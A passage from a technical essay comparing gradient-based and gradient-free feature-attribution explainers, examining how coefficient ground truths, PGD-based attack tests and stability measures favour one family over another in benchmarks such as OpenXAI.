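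Testers also have to specify how close "near the input" is. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a small network on a two-feature classification problem and chose 50 points close to its decision boundary. Around each point he fitted a logistic model, as a LIME-like explainer would, to Gaussian samples with a standard deviation of 1. The mean squared difference between the fitted model and the network was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 within a distance of 0.3 from the point. Only about 4 per cent of the samples fall that close, so the error there has little effect on the overall average. The reported "local" error of the same explanation could therefore differ by a factor of about two, depending on the distance the tester chooses.

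Some comparisons between the families are still informative under these conditions. A tester can compare explainers that estimate the same quantity, such as SmoothGrad and C-LIME, on their accuracy for a given number of queries. A removal test can compare explainers that estimate removal effects, as long as they use the same reference values as the test. A tester can also measure an outcome that none of the eight explainers was fitted to predict, such as the smallest change to the chosen features that reverses a decision. The framework doesn't determine in advance which explainer will do best on that measure, though those that measure local sensitivity may have an advantage when the changes are very small.

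If a model could be arbitrarily complex, an attribution from either family can be exactly right about the quantity it measures and still give the user no information about how the model will classify other inputs. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some of the ways in which the model might classify other inputs. By this definition, the gradient at one point is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but becomes informative once the user knows that the model's slopes and curvature are small. SHAP's scores are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but become informative once the user knows that the tree is shallow.

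## What happens when the correct answer is taken to be the model's gradient?

Logistic regression is one of the few classifiers simple enough to read directly. It adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability:

$$z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sum $z$ is the log-odds and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The coefficients $w_i$ fully determine how the model uses its features, so some researchers treat them as the true explanation of each prediction and score explainers by how closely their explanations agree with the coefficients.

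The coefficients are also the model's gradient before the sigmoid, since the derivative of $z$ with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$. After the sigmoid, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = w_i \, p(1-p)$$

*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) points out that the factor $p(1-p)$ is positive and the same for every feature, so it changes neither the signs nor the ranking. We therefore know before running any test that the plain gradient will get a perfect score on any measure that compares signs or ranks. SmoothGrad will too, apart from rounding, because averaging over nearby points changes only the common factor.

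### The OpenXAI results

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) built *OpenXAI*, an open-source benchmark for tabular data that uses this design. They compared six explainers and a baseline of random scores on seven real datasets and one synthetic one. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units, and explained up to 1,000 test rows. The figures here come from the revised version of their paper.

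Only the logistic regression has coefficients to compare attributions with. Feature agreement is the fraction of the top $K$ features shared by the attribution and the coefficients. Rank agreement also requires each shared feature to hold the same position, sign agreement requires it to have the same sign, and a fourth measure requires both. The remaining two measures, Spearman's rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both lists put in the same order, use the whole ranking.

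The table gives three of these measures for HELOC, the home-equity credit data that Han and colleagues also used. The last column is the prediction gap, which doesn't use the coefficients.

| Explainer | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Rank correlation | Prediction gap, top features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 |
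| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.682 | 0.946 | 0.076 |
| Gradient times input | 0.205 | 0.029 | 0.291 | 0.046 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.029 | 0.291 | 0.045 |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.039 |

The appendix describes feature agreement as an average over every possible $K$. With 23 features, random scores would then average about 0.52, but the published average is 0.149. Averaging over only the top quarter of the ranking, $K$ from 1 to 6, would give 0.152 by chance, and the random scores on the other datasets fit the same rule. The published figures therefore seem to cover only the highest-ranked features.

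Gradient times input uses derivatives but scores about as badly as SHAP, while LIME only queries the model and scores almost perfectly, so the results don't split into gradient-based and gradient-free groups. The pattern is similar on the other datasets, where LIME's feature agreement ranges from 0.822 to 0.999 and SHAP's from 0.140 to 0.544.

### Why correct SHAP scores can look random

For the log-odds of a logistic regression, the exact SHAP score of a feature is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, its coefficient times its difference from the reference value. Suppose the coefficients are (4, 3, 2), the reference values are zero and an applicant's features, scaled to run from 0 to 1, are (0.1, 0.5, 0.9). The SHAP scores are then (0.4, 1.5, 1.8). They add up to 3.7, the difference between this applicant's log-odds and those of an applicant whose features are all zero.

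This order is the reverse of the coefficients'. The two rankings share no feature at $K = 1$ and one of two at $K = 2$, so their average agreement is 0.25. Random rankings would average 0.5, so SHAP can compute its own quantity exactly and still do worse than chance. Explaining the probability instead of the log-odds wouldn't help. The sigmoid changes the sizes of the scores but not the order of their signed values, because a feature that adds more to $z$ also raises the probability more, whichever other features are present.

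Sampling error might also have lowered SHAP's scores, since OpenXAI used only 500 samples per explanation. But gradient times input involves no sampling, and it ranks the features of a logistic regression by the same products, $w_i x_i$, as SHAP does with zero as the reference value. Its feature agreement is within 0.016 of SHAP's on all eight datasets. This strongly suggests that the difference between a coefficient and a contribution accounts for most of SHAP's low score. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about financial distress, gradient times input scored 0.124 and SHAP scored 0.140, both below the random baseline of 0.197.

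Integrated Gradients would normally belong with these two, because its formula multiplies the average gradient by $x_i - x'_i$. The settings in OpenXAI's appendix turn that multiplication off, leaving only the average gradient along the path. For a logistic regression, this is the coefficient vector times a constant, so the score of 1.000 is again guaranteed. With the multiplication on and zero as the reference value, Integrated Gradients would rank the features exactly as gradient times input does, and its feature agreement on HELOC would fall to 0.205. In the version OpenXAI tested, the attributions also no longer add up to the change in the model's output.

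### Why LIME sides with the gradient here

LIME's result also depends on its settings. OpenXAI turned off the default binning of continuous columns and set LIME to draw its samples around the applicant, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. A linear model fitted to such samples estimates how much the output changes per unit of each feature. This is the same procedure as C-LIME, except for how the samples are weighted. C-LIME's expected attribution equals SmoothGrad's when both use the same noise. OpenXAI also gave SmoothGrad a standard deviation of 0.1, so LIME and SmoothGrad were estimating almost the same quantity.

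If LIME had switched features on and off instead, an unpenalised fit to the log-odds would have matched SHAP's scores. Readers therefore learn little from a benchmark result for "LIME" on tabular data unless they know the sampling method.

### The prediction gap is not an independent check

OpenXAI's second kind of faithfulness measure, the prediction gap, also works for neural networks. It resembles the noise test of Han and colleagues. The benchmark adds noise to an attribution's top features and records how much the predicted probability changes. A larger change counts as better. For continuous features, the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the benchmark averages over 100 draws.

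Additive noise favours explainers that measure local sensitivity, as it did in Han and colleagues' experiments, so it is unsurprising that the prediction gap on HELOC groups the explainers the same way the coefficients do. The gap is 0.076 for the first four explainers in the table and 0.045 or 0.046 for SHAP and gradient times input.

The same grouping appears for the neural network on HELOC, where no coefficients are available. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME and the unmultiplied Integrated Gradients score between 0.079 and 0.082, while gradient times input scores 0.046, SHAP 0.044 and the random baseline 0.042. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME are the most faithful to the model. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that these three best identify the features to which the model is locally sensitive.

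The neural network for German Credit is an exception, with gradient times input (0.065) and SHAP (0.063) beating the other explainers, which score between 0.053 and 0.057. Many of that dataset's features are categorical and cannot be changed by adding a little noise, so OpenXAI flips them with a probability of about 8 per cent. A flip changes a feature by its full range, much as removing it does, which may be why the explainers that measure contributions do better.

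### A second case with the same standard

Potyka and colleagues used the gradient as the correct answer for both kinds of model. They trained classifiers on three datasets with continuous features: measurements of genuine and forged banknotes, measurements of cell nuclei from breast tumours, and medical data for predicting diabetes in Pima women. For logistic regression, LIME's average rank correlation with the coefficients ranged from 0.976 to 1.000, and SHAP's from −0.073 to 0.272.

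They then trained networks with five hidden layers of eight units and compared each explainer with the network's own gradient. LIME's correlation with the gradient ranged from 0.84 to 0.94 and SHAP's from 0.26 to 0.30. They note that a low correlation is hard to interpret here because nobody knows the correct answer for a network.

For logistic regression, Potyka and colleagues are less cautious and say that SHAP's scores look quite random. One of their examples allows a different reading. In the diabetes model, body mass index has a coefficient of 2.855, so a higher index raises the predicted risk. For the first test patient, SHAP gives it a score of −0.006. SHAP should return a score like this for someone whose index is slightly below the reference value, because that difference slightly lowers her predicted risk. The coefficient describes how her predicted risk would change if her index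 rose. They also report that trying other settings for SHAP did not improve its results, as one would expect if SHAP was accurately estimating a different quantity.

Their argument for the gradient is partly mathematical. They call an attribution $a$ locally quantitatively faithful if

$$f(x + h) = f(x) + h \cdot a + e(h), \qquad \frac{e(h)}{\|h\|} \to 0 \text{ as } h \to 0$$

and prove that for a differentiable model only the gradient satisfies this condition. The proof is correct, but the condition is the definition of a derivative. It shows that the gradient is the best answer to a question about very small changes, and leaves open whether a user is asking that question. Potyka and colleagues acknowledge this when they call it "a philosophical question" whether attribution scores should represent the gradient.

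### The same kind of model with a different standard

Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, also began with logistic regression but chose $w_i x_i$ as the true score of each feature. These products, plus the intercept, add up to the log-odds of the individual prediction. In the paper's example, the model has two equal coefficients of 0.422 and the input is (1, 0). Both features matter equally to the model as a whole, but only the first contributes to this prediction, so the true scores are 0.422 and 0.

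Their 20 datasets include banknotes, breast cancer and Pima diabetes, apparently the same data that Potyka and colleagues used. The table compares the average rank correlations for logistic regression under the two standards.

| Dataset | LIME, against $w_i$ | SHAP, against $w_i$ | LIME, against $w_i x_i$ | SHAP, against $w_i x_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 1.000 | −0.073 | 0.810 | 0.898 |
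| Breast cancer | 0.986 | 0.272 | 0.811 | 0.833 |
| Pima diabetes | 0.976 | 0.166 | 0.775 | 0.856 |

SHAP goes from almost no correlation to a strong one, and overtakes LIME on all three datasets. The studies differ in more than the standard. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues explained the log-odds and ranked scores by absolute size. They also report changing only the function that the LIME software explained, so LIME presumably ran with its default bins. With bins, LIME compares the range containing the feature's value with the rest of the column, which makes its scores more like contributions and may explain why it still does well in the right-hand half of the table.

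SHAP's advantage doesn't extend to all 20 datasets. When Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues standardised the numerical columns, LIME's average correlation was 0.497 and SHAP's was 0.396. When they used min-max scaling instead, LIME's fell to 0.150 while SHAP's stayed at 0.397. A third scaling method gave 0.315 for LIME and 0.618 for SHAP. The models' accuracy hardly changed.

The standard depends on how the features are scaled, because $w_i x_i$ treats zero as the absence of a feature. Zero is the average value in a standardised column but the lowest value in a column scaled from minimum to maximum. SHAP usually takes its reference values from a sample of the data instead, so it can compute contributions correctly relative to those values and still disagree with the standard. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues leave the cause of the reversal open, but this mismatch of reference values could account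 for some of it.

SHAP also outperformed LIME in a text classification example. *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (2021) compares explanations of a logistic regression on text containing medical terms with the local effects calculated from the trained model. SHAP's list of features matched the model's own except for one word, while LIME's had only two words in common with it. This is the opposite of OpenXAI's ordering, but it comes from the one comparison the paper illustrates.

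### Are coefficients what users want?

The practical argument for this design is that people who work with linear models already read the coefficients. *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (2021) takes the weights of a logistic regression as the correct answer, citing the model's transparency and wide acceptance among regulators. Using coefficients also avoids the need to choose a reference value. For some questions about a single case, such as which small change would raise an applicant's score fastest, coefficients are the right standard.

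However, coefficients describe the model as a whole and are the same for every applicant, so an explainer that ignored the input and always returned the same list could get a perfect score. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a competing explainer, makes this objection to OpenXAI and adds that OpenXAI's standard favors gradient methods and LIME over SHAP.

Suppose a lender refuses a loan to an applicant who has never missed a payment, and missed payments have the largest coefficient in the lender's linear model. Ranking features by coefficient would put missed payments first among the reasons for the refusal, even though the applicant's record on them improved the score. Measuring each feature's contribution relative to an average applicant would instead count that record in the applicant's favour. People who use linear models to explain individual decisions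 therefore need these contributions, even if they use the coefficients to check the model.

Coefficients, like gradients, depend on how the columns are scaled. OpenXAI scales every column by its minimum and maximum, so a coefficient in its tests is the effect of moving across the feature's observed range. One extreme value can stretch that range, enlarge the coefficient and move the feature up the "true" ranking, even if the model treats ordinary applicants the same as before.

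### Converting the scores before comparing them

A fairer version of the test starts by stating the target, either the slope or the contribution from a named reference value. It then converts every attribution to that quantity before scoring it. For a linear model the conversion is simple:

$$\text{slope}_i = \frac{\text{contribution}_i}{x_i - x'_i}, \qquad \text{contribution}_i = \text{slope}_i \times (x_i - x'_i)$$

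Yeh and colleagues' infidelity score requires the same division, which turns SHAP's scores in the earlier example back into the coefficients, (4, 3, 2). OpenXAI in effect made this conversion for Integrated Gradients by turning off its multiplication, but not for SHAP or gradient times input.

Converting slopes to contributions is safer than converting contributions to slopes, which requires dividing by $x_i - x'_i$. Division fails when a feature equals its reference value, because SHAP then gives it a score of zero regardless of its coefficient. It also magnifies sampling error when the two values are close. If $x_i - x'_i$ is 0.01 and SHAP's score is off by 0.02, the converted score is off by 2, which equals the smallest coefficient in the example. A tester who wants slopes can leave such features out or choose more distant reference values for them.

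All explainers should also explain the same output, preferably the log-odds, because the sigmoid makes the relation between slopes and contributions nonlinear. With these changes, every explainer in the OpenXAI table except the random baseline should be close to correct on a logistic regression. Any remaining differences would come from sampling error, penalties on the coefficients or software mistakes. The test would still be useful for checking an implementation, but it could no longer be used to rank the two families.

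On a curved model, conversion removes only part of the disagreement. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 1$, with a reference value of 0, SHAP's score is 1. Dividing this score by the distance between the two points, which is also 1, gives their average slope of 1. The gradient at $x = 1$ is 2. The low correlations that Potyka and colleagues found for SHAP on neural networks would probably rise after conversion, but not necessarily to 1.

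For a network, the tester needs a separate correct answer for each quantity an explainer might estimate. For local sensitivity, the correct answer is the derivative. For contributions, it can be the exact Shapley values if the dataset has few features. The diabetes data, for example, has eight features and so only 256 on/off combinations, which lets a tester calculate exact Shapley values for a chosen set of reference values. That standard would favour SHAP by construction, just as using coefficients favours the plain gradient. A tester could therefore use it to measure how accurately an explainer estimates Shapley values, but not to decide whether users should prefer those values to slopes.

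## What happens when gradients are used to attack the features an explainer picks?

*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) tests explainers by the smallest change that flips a model's decision, a measure that is neither a coefficient nor a gradient. One attack changes the features that an explainer ranks highest, and a second changes all the others while those stay fixed. If the explainer has found the important features, the second attack should need a larger change.

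For a set of features $S$, the quantity they measure is

$$\epsilon_S = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that } x + \delta \text{ gets a different class from } x \text{ and } \delta_i = 0 \text{ for } i \notin S$$

The test has four steps:

1. Rank the features by their attribution scores and take the top 5 per cent as the chosen set.
2. Find the smallest change confined to the chosen set that flips the decision. A smaller value is better.
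3. Find the smallest change confined to all the other features that flips the decision. A larger value is better.
4. Repeat for the top 10 per cent, 15 per cent and so on up to 45 per cent, plot both values against the size of the chosen set, and compute the area under each curve.

Computing the exact minimum is intractable for modern networks, so Hsieh and colleagues estimate it with PGD. They pick a distance and run PGD within it for 100 steps, undoing any change to features outside the permitted set after each step. If the decision flips, they try a shorter distance, and if not, a longer one. The result can overestimate the minimum but never underestimate it.

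### Why avoid reference values?

Hsieh and colleagues wanted to avoid the reference values that deletion and insertion tests need. If the reference value is black, removing a black pixel changes nothing, so an explainer gains little by correctly highlighting a dark-coloured dog. They prove that a feature equal to its reference value cannot affect a deletion or insertion score, however much the model relies on it. Blurring has the same weakness where the image is already blurred, and filling in removed pixels with a generative model introduces that model's biases.

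An attack can also reveal features that matter because of what is missing. In a handwritten 1, the black area to the left of the stroke supports the prediction, because white pixels there could turn the digit into a 4 or a 7. PGD can find that change, but a test that sets pixels to black would miss it because those pixels are already black.

Like the plain gradient, the test still depends on how the features are scaled, because a one-unit change in any feature counts equally in the distance $\|\delta\|_2$.

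### The results

Hsieh and colleagues tested explainers on 100 random examples each from ImageNet (photographs), MNIST (handwritten digits) and Yahoo! Answers (questions). The table gives the ImageNet results. Expected Gradients has the same formula as GradientSHAP, and the optimised mask comes from Fong and Vedaldi. Hsieh and colleagues designed Greedy-AS to do well on their test.

| Explainer | Change to chosen features (lower is better) | Change to other features (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
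|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 43.97 | 31.62 | 219.52 | 183.66 |
| Plain gradient | 45.53 | 27.13 | 276.78 | 86.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 46.28 | 26.01 | 256.51 | 109.94 |
| Expected Gradients | 48.82 | 26.88 | 244.88 | 150.81 |
| Random scores | 56.11 | 17.98 | 314.82 | 31.73 |
| Occlusion | 58.46 | 22.29 | 290.10 | 63.90 |
| SHAP | 60.02 | 18.25 | 143.27 | 28.06 |
| Optimised mask | 158.01 | 21.56 | 615.13 | 135.98 |

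SHAP does worse than random scores when PGD attacks the chosen features, yet it has the best deletion score by a wide margin. The plain gradient ranks near the top in the first column and in the middle for deletion.

On the other two datasets, the plain gradient again beats SHAP and occlusion on both attack measures, while the removal tests give mixed results.

| Dataset and measure | Plain gradient | SHAP | Occlusion | Random scores |
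|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, chosen features (lower) | 91.72 | 101.49 | 104.38 | 193.75 |
| MNIST, other features (higher) | 88.00 | 75.48 | 74.14 | 64.44 |
| MNIST, deletion (lower) | 153.58 | 213.32 | 274.77 | 312.07 |
| MNIST, insertion (higher) | 174.18 | 125.93 | 121.99 | 51.71 |
| Yahoo! Answers, chosen features (lower) | 2.91 | 3.34 | 4.04 | 7.64 |
| Yahoo! Answers, other features (higher) | 1.97 | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.71 |
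| Yahoo! Answers, deletion (lower) | 2.57 | 2.23 | 2.07 | 2.63 |
| Yahoo! Answers, insertion (higher) | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

In both tables, the removal tests put SHAP and occlusion at a disadvantage because these methods used zero as their reference value, while the tests replaced removed features with random values.

On the test by Hsieh and colleagues, Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients score almost as well as the plain gradient, and on MNIST Expected Gradients beats it on both attack measures. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that the plain gradient does well because it assumes no reference value, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the other two methods both use reference values.

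Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP's deletion score on ImageNet reflects artefacts, meaning pixels that are vulnerable to changes but have no meaning to a person. This fits poorly with their own first column, where pixels vulnerable to small changes would have given SHAP a low score, but its score was worse than random. If SHAP did find artefacts, they must be pixels that matter only when they change a lot. Hsieh and colleagues also describe SHAP's ImageNet maps as noisy, so sampling error may partly explain its poor results. However, occlusion also scored worse than random, and it involves no sampling.

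### Why small changes favour the gradient

The definition of $\epsilon_S$ gives a simpler reason to expect the plain gradient to do well, although Hsieh and colleagues do not make this argument.

Let $m(x)$ be the decision margin, the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. The decision flips when the margin reaches zero. Suppose the margin is linear near $x$, with gradient $g$. A change $\delta$ confined to $S$ then alters the margin by $\sum_{i \in S} g_i \delta_i$. Among changes of a given length, the one that points directly against the gradient lowers the margin most, by its length times $\sqrt{\sum_{i \in S} g_i^2}$. The smallest change that flips the decision is therefore

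$$\epsilon_S = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i \in S} g_i^2}}$$

Choosing the $K$ features with the largest absolute gradients makes this as small as possible. The remaining features then have the smallest absolute gradients, so the same choice also gets the best possible score on the second measure, and no explainer can beat the gradient of the margin at any $K$.

The earlier model $f(x) = 5x_1 + x_2$ outputs 5 at $(0.2, 4)$. If the decision flips when the output falls to 4.5, the smallest change that flips it is 0.1 for $x_1$ alone and 0.5 for $x_2$ alone. When each explainer picks one feature, the gradient picks $x_1$ and scores 0.1, while SHAP picks $x_2$ and scores 0.5. A random choice would average 0.3. SHAP does worse than random even though the test has no sampling error or reference value and needs no search, since the smallest changes can be calculated directly. A test that set the chosen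 feature to zero would instead rank SHAP above the gradient.

The bias therefore doesn't come from PGD. A perfect search without derivatives would produce the same ranking, because when changes are small, the size of the change needed to flip a decision measures local sensitivity.

The argument assumes that the explainer's gradient ranks features as the margin's gradient does, and that the margin stays roughly linear until the prediction flips. Explainers usually differentiate the predicted class's score instead of the margin. With two classes, the gradient of the predicted class's probability gives the same ranking as the margin's gradient, but with more classes the rankings can differ. The margin is also less likely to stay roughly linear as the change needed to flip the prediction grows.

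The results fit the argument fairly well. On ImageNet, Greedy-AS took 136 seconds per image to search for the features that are easiest to attack. The plain gradient took 0.024 seconds, and the difference between their scores on the chosen features was not statistically significant. The optimised mask also supports the argument, because it follows gradients but measures removal effects, and it has the worst score in the first column. Access to gradients evidently doesn't help an explainer that estimates a different quantity.

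The linear account fails for a simplified version of Greedy-AS, which ranks features individually by how far each one lowers $\epsilon_S$. With a linear margin it would start with the same features as the plain gradient, but on MNIST it scored 171.56, against 91.72 for the gradient. Hsieh and colleagues attribute this to interactions between features, which the simplified version ignores. Changing a digit's class through one pixel also takes an enormous change to that pixel, if it is possible at all, so the linear formula is of little use in that case.

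### Later runs of the same test

Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, ran the chosen-features test on 11 explainers, again with PGD. The plain gradient beat both occlusion and RISE on all three datasets. The gap was largest on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where the plain gradient scored 0.026, occlusion 0.232 and RISE 0.385. The gap was narrow on ImageNet, where the plain gradient scored 0.769, occlusion 0.821 and RISE 0.818.

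The most useful result for comparing the families comes from empirical EVA, a gradient-free explainer. It makes small random changes to the input and records how close any of them comes to flipping the decision, then repeats this with one group of features held fixed. The group's score is the difference between the two results. Empirical EVA only queries the model, yet in the attack test it scored 0.067 on MNIST and 0.022 on CIFAR-10, slightly better than the plain gradient's 0.071 and 0.026. So a gradient-free explainer can beat a gradient-based one on a test that uses gradients, provided it measures the effect of small changes.

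Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, applied the test to text. Their attack changes only the embeddings of the chosen words (the lists of numbers that represent those words inside the model). They compared the results with a removal test, which measures how much the model's confidence drops when the chosen words are removed. The table gives the scores for BERT, a transformer language model, on film reviews (SST-2), business reviews (Yelp) and news articles (AGNews).

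| Explainer | Attack, SST-2 (lower is better) | Attack, Yelp | Attack, AGNews | Removal, SST-2 (higher is better) | Removal, Yelp | Removal, AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.546 | 1.034 | 1.041 | 0.371 | 0.273 | 0.251 |
| Gradient times input | 0.814 | 1.363 | 1.379 | 0.257 | 0.240 | 0.081 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.711 | 1.350 | 1.251 | 0.420 | 0.417 | 0.284 |
| Occlusion | 0.655 | 1.135 | 1.330 | 0.498 | 0.480 | 0.233 |
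| LIME | 0.626 | 1.260 | 1.178 | 0.562 | 0.511 | 0.461 |
| Random scores | 0.853 | 1.641 | 1.790 | 0.202 | 0.166 | 0.039 |

The plain gradient beats LIME and occlusion in every attack column. In the removal columns, LIME beats the plain gradient on all three datasets and occlusion beats it on two. LIME's strong removal scores suggest it estimated the quantity it targets well, so sampling error probably doesn't explain its lower attack scores. Gradient times input also uses derivatives, but it does worse than both gradient-free explainers under attack.

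The contrast is sharper for a BiLSTM, an older type of network, on AGNews. There the plain gradient has the best attack score of these explainers (10.485), but its removal score (0.061) is no better than that of random scores (0.062).

Yin and colleagues also plotted scores for BERT on Yelp against the number of words attacked. Occlusion did well when there were only a few words, but an explainer based on PGD steps gradually overtook it as the number grew. We would expect this from the linear formula, because an attack on few words needs a large change, and the slope at the original input is a poorer guide to the effect of large changes.

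They prefer small changes to removal partly because removal produces broken sentences unlike anything in the training data. They checked this on a parser, which works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Its output was about 0.95 similar to the original after an attack, compared with about 0.8 after removal. This is an advantage of the attack test, but it doesn't make the test neutral between explainers that measure the effect of small changes and those that measure the effect of removal.

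### When PGD finds nothing

A second bias does come from the search. PGD needs a gradient that points towards the decision boundary, and some networks don't provide one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine published defences and found that seven only appeared to work because they made gradients useless. Some made the gradient missing or wrong, some made it random, and some made it vanish or explode by passing it through a very deep computation. New attacks designed around these obstacles defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

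The problem also occurs in models without defenses, the only kind Hsieh and colleagues tested. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained three convolutional networks in the standard way and found that numerical instability caused gradients to be computed as 0. PGD then failed on some images even with no limit on how much it could change them. Changing the attack's loss function solved the problem.

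Rounding alone can produce a zero gradient. The derivative of a sigmoid output $p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$. At a log-odds of 20, $p$ is within about two billionths of 1. Single-precision arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, so a program that computes the derivative from the rounded value gets 0 for every feature.

For a comparison of explainers, the worst case is a gradient that vanishes for some features and not others. Consider the margin

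$$m(x_1, x_2) = 1 - 0.5\,x_1 - 2\max(0,\, x_2 - 0.1)$$

at the input (0, 0). Its gradient is (−0.5, 0), so the plain gradient ranks $x_1$ first. Flipping the decision through $x_1$ takes a change of 2, while flipping it through $x_2$ takes only 0.6, so $x_2$ is the better choice by the test's own definition. With reference values of 1, SHAP gives the features scores of 0.5 and 1.8 and correctly picks $x_2$. But a PGD search that starts at (0, 0) and may change only $x_2$ sees a slope of zero and never moves. The test records a failure for SHAP's feature and a success for the gradient's. The explainer and the search share a blind spot, so the test confirms the explainer's mistake.

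We don't know how often this happens in published comparisons. Yin and colleagues report that gradients become zero at some inputs to their text models, which they blame for the near-random removal scores of gradient times input on BERT. Taking several PGD steps often avoided the problem in their experiments, which suggests that many flat regions are small enough for a search to leave. Hsieh and colleagues chose the PGD settings that gave the tightest estimates. This reduces ordinary search error but can't help where the gradient is exactly zero.

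Athalye and colleagues list warning signs of useless gradients. An attack that only queries the model may beat one that uses gradients, random sampling may find changes that flip the decision where PGD finds none, or an attack may fail even with no limit on the changes. The last sign is hard to use here, because changing only 5 per cent of the pixels may not be enough to flip the decision.

Passing these checks doesn't prove that the gradients are sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, constructed a counterexample that shows no warning sign even though its robustness comes mainly from useless gradients. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes a subtler failure that the usual checks also miss, in which one term of the attack's loss dominates and sends the search in a poor direction.

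The checks are still worth running. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, an attack that estimates slopes from random queries. SPSA was weaker than PGD on nearly all the models, including two neural networks, but it was stronger on one kernel classifier, so that classifier's gradients were misleading PGD. The cases where PGD was stronger are weaker evidence about the gradients, because SPSA used only 16 or 32 samples per estimate and could have missed a flip for that reason.

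### Replacing the search

Decision-only attacks use the model's predicted class instead of gradients. They start from a heavily altered input that the model already puts in a different class, then move it back towards the original while the class stays different. Hsieh and colleagues note that these attacks would extend the test to tree-based models and nearest-neighbour classifiers. In the example with the flat slope, such an attack could start at $x_2 = 1$ and work back to 0.6.

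An attack gives an upper bound on $\epsilon_S$. Formal verification gives a lower bound by proving that no change below a certain size can flip the decision. If the lower bound for SHAP's features exceeds the upper bound for the gradient's features, then the gradient's features are easier to attack, even if PGD missed smaller changes that flip the decision.

Verification is rarely practical on the networks people want to explain. The exact problem is NP-hard, and Hsieh and colleagues decided against verifiers because they are slow and give loose bounds on ordinary networks. Yin and colleagues could not apply their verifier to BERT, and Fel and colleagues had to replace part of the verification with sampling on ImageNet, which gave up the guarantee. Progress since then has been limited. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports an MNIST example that used a network from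 research on easier-to-verify models. Even there, the explanation a verifier could compute in practice for one digit was too large to be meaningful. Loose bounds could also introduce a new bias if they are looser for the features that one family of explainers tends to choose.

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison with a different attack to check whether the ranking of explainers changes. Such a study could also settle why Greedy-AS does so well. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Robustness* that Greedy-AS optimises the quantity the test measures. Fel and colleagues attribute its success to PGD, which both Greedy-AS and the test rely on, so they share its failures. If Greedy-AS kept its lead under a decision-only attack, shared failures could not be the main cause.

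Kiourti and colleagues also object that evaluations based on attacks depend on how robust the model is. In the linear formula, $\epsilon_S$ is proportional to the margin $m(x)$, which does not depend on the explainer. *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2022) therefore warns against using the score to compare different networks. Within one network, images with large margins can dominate the average. A tester could divide $\epsilon_S$ by the smallest change that flips the decision when every feature can change, which cancels the margin in the linear case.

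A better search would correct errors like the one in the flat-slope example, but it would not change the result for $5x_1 + x_2$. Even for a decision tree, which has no useful gradient, a test of small changes favours features whose values lie near one of the tree's thresholds. That is appropriate when the user wants to know which small change would reverse a decision.

A gap between the two families could come from gradient access or from what each explainer measures. A tester can check which by adding a gradient-free explainer that measures the effect of small input changes. C-LIME is a natural choice because its expected attribution equals SmoothGrad's. If C-LIME scores about as well as SmoothGrad while SHAP falls behind, SHAP's lack of gradients doesn't explain its lower score.

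## Is the stability of the two families measured on equal terms?

Researchers often describe LIME and SHAP as less stable than gradient-based explainers. The claim goes back to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. They scored an explainer by how fast its attribution can change near an input:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|a(x) - a(y)\|_2}{\|x - y\|_2}$$

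A local Lipschitz estimate of 3 means that, for the worst input within distance $\epsilon$, the attribution changed three times as much as the input did.

A tester cannot check every point near $x$, so they have to search for the one where the explanation changes most. For an explainer without randomness, the search may underestimate the largest change but cannot overestimate it, so a weaker search makes the explainer look more stable. Suppose large changes occur in 1 per cent of the neighbourhood. A random search has a 33 per cent chance of finding one in 40 tries and an 87 per cent chance in 200.

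### The original comparison

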